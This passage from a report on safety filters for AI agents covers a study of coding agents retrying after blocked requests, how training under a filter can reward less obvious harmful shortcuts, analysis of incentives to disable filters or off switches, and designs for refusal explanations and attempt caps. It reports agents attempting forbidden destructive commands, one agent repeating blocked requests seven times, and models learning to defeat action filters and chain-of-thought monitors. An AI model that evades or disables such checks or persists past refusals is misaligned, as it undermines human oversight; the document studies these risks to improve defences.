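| Destructive shortcut: tried it | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The rows overlap because an agent could try the forbidden route and then stop and report the refusal. Most agents that didn't ask a person didn't go ahead either, and no destructive command succeeded.

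The other two boundaries were a planted instruction to send out an access token and a planted recommendation to install an invented software package. In 90 of the runs, covering every boundary except the package, a filter checked requests to the service. Agents made forbidden requests in five of those runs, all with OpenCode, and the filter blocked every one. In four of the five, the agent made no more forbidden requests after the first was blocked. In the other, it made seven before stopping, and it reported in its final message that the filter had blocked it.

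This suggests that most current coding agents accept a clear refusal, but the evidence is thin. Only five runs show what an agent did after the filter blocked it, and all five involve the same agent. The tasks were small, so the agents had little to gain by persisting. The refusal messages also made clear that they came from a filter, and an agent might persist more after an error that looks like a technical fault. A scripting error left the study without most of its planned unfiltered runs, so it cannot show whether the filter made agents more or less persistent. Dhuri was also the only judge of whether each final message reported a refusal or asked for a decision.

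### Training with a filter in place

If developers train an agent with a filter switched on, the filter's refusals can change how the agent behaves in every later run. The effect depends largely on what the training process records when the filter blocks an action. Suppose a driving program learns by trial and reward. Close to a wall, "keep going" would cause a crash and earn −100, while "brake" earns 1. The filter always blocks "keep going".

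| How training treats the blocked action | What the program learns about "keep going" |
|---|---|
| Silently brake instead, and credit the result to "keep going" | It earns 1, the same as braking |
| Brake instead, and credit the result to "brake" | Nothing |
| Brake instead, and give "keep going" a reward of −10 | It is much worse than braking |

After silent replacement, the program has no reason to prefer braking, and it may hit the wall if someone removes the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues, who described both silent replacement and penalties in their 2018 work on shields, accepted this and noted that an agent trained by replacement still needs its shield afterwards. If the training credits the result to "brake", the program's estimate for "keep going" stays at its starting guess, because the program never experiences what happens when it keeps going.

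Penalizing the program for a blocked action teaches it to avoid that action without having to crash. But the program learns what the filter blocks, which is not quite the same as what is dangerous. If the training reward doesn't include the harm, a harmful action that the filter misses carries no penalty.

Training can then select for such actions. Suppose a harmful shortcut earns 10 if the filter allows it and −1 if the filter blocks it. The filter misses an obvious version of the shortcut 5% of the time and a less obvious version 50% of the time. Their average rewards are

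obvious: 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45

less obvious: 0.50 × 10 − 0.50 × 1 = 4.5.

Training discourages obvious shortcuts and encourages less obvious ones. Before training, the agent might propose 90 obvious shortcuts and 10 less obvious ones, and the filter would miss 9.5 of them on average. After training, it might propose 20, all less obvious, and the filter would miss 10. The firm would see blocks fall from about 90 to 10 and might conclude that the agent was safer, although about as much harm was getting through. The miss rate would have risen from 9.5% to 50% without any change to the filter.

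In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) cite Saunders and colleagues, who found that an agent had learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. Similarly, the model in Anwar and colleagues' rigged mathematics test learned to get past a chain-of-thought monitor.

Langlois and Everitt prove that the outcome depends on the learning method. In their model, the filter is a function that gives the probability of each action taking effect, given the situation and what the agent intended to do. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action a in situation s as

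Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average over the next situation s′ of the largest Q(s′, a′)),

where R is the immediate reward and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The largest value is taken over every possible next action a′, including those the filter would block, so the filter has no effect on the solution. The learner ends up with the behaviour that would be best if there were no filter. It therefore has no incentive to disable or deceive the filter, but it may go on proposing a blocked action indefinitely.

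Sarsa, a related method, uses the agent's next action instead of the best one. If developers supply the action that the filter let through, the agent has an incentive to steer towards situations where the filter interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch. If they supply the action the agent intended, it learns the same behaviour as Q-learning. Evolution strategies, which compare complete ways of behaving by their total reward, give the agent an incentive to seek out situations where the filter interferes less and to choose actions that don't trigger it.

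A developer could therefore choose a method that ignores the filter. However, a learner that ignores the filter will also ignore damage to itself, because a broken motor changes its actions in much the same way. This choice may also not be available for language models. Developers usually train them by making outputs that led to high rewards more likely. In that respect, their training is closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, so they probably still have an incentive to get past the filter.

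### Explaining the refusal

An agent that knows why the filter blocked its action may be able to correct it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models on simulated customer service tasks. In one condition, the filter reported only that the action had not run. In the other, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

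With explanations, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of blocked actions that agents later corrected rose from 34 to 48. But agents corrected fewer than one blocked action in ten. They completed 70.9% of tasks with explanations and 68.9% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. With no filter, they completed 72.7%. The largest model did worse with explanations, at 71.2% compared with 75.9%.

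Explanations could also help an agent find gaps in the rules. A language model that checked runs for broken rules, including some that the filter didn't cover, found them in 5.6% of runs when the filter gave bare refusals and 6.5% when it gave explanations. The difference is small and may be chance. The risk should also depend on what the rule requires. In the LEANGUARD design, the customer has to confirm on a screen that the agent doesn't control, so telling the agent about this rule doesn't help it fake a confirmation. But if a judge objects to the wording of a request, the agent can change that wording by itself.

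Sankar and colleagues also built a program that searches for a permitted version of a blocked call. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70, the program can suggest 40 instead, provided the task allows a smaller amount. On recorded refusals, it found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 calls that the filter had blocked because of their arguments. Agents have not yet used the program in live runs. It would save them from guessing, but a suggestion of 40 would also reveal exactly how much of the budget remains.

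### Limiting attempts and calling a person

A cap on attempts limits n in the retry formula. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a filter for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The filter explains each block and lets the agent revise its action a fixed number of times. Auto mode hands over to the user after three consecutive refusals or 20 in total. If errors are independent and the miss rate is 17%, three attempts give a 43% chance of at least one miss, and 20 give about 98%. A high cap therefore gives little protection unless the filter's errors are strongly correlated or the filter becomes stricter after each refusal.

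A low cap ends more legitimate jobs, so somebody has to deal with the cases it stops. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a filter that permanently blocks a call once the agent has used up its attempts, then alerts a person. The alert includes the full history and every explanation the filter gave. This gives the person more information than a single command would, and the repeated refusals are themselves a warning. That should help with the fatigue that made testers approve most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but only if alerts are rare. A filter like Ray's strict one, which stopped 78% of calls, could send the manager so many alerts that she approved them without reading them.

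### Telling the agent what happened

Whether or not the firm explains why it blocked an action, the agent needs to know whether the action took effect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists 13 ways a tool call can end and what the harness should tell the model after each. If the user closes the session before answering an approval request, the harness should tell the model that the call did not run and that nobody refused it, so the model may ask again. If the program crashes before recording a result, the harness should tell the model that the outcome is unknown and that it must check before repeating the call.

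Suppose the program crashes while the office assistant is paying the supplier £480. If the harness reports that the payment failed, the assistant may pay twice, and if it reports success, the supplier may never get the money. Sankar and colleagues' filter guards against double payment by recording a single-use operation before it runs and blocking any repeat while the outcome is unknown.

When the filter blocks the payment, the harness can report the block to the assistant. A false report of success might discourage the assistant from trying again, but the assistant could then mark the invoice as paid and tell the supplier that the money was on its way.
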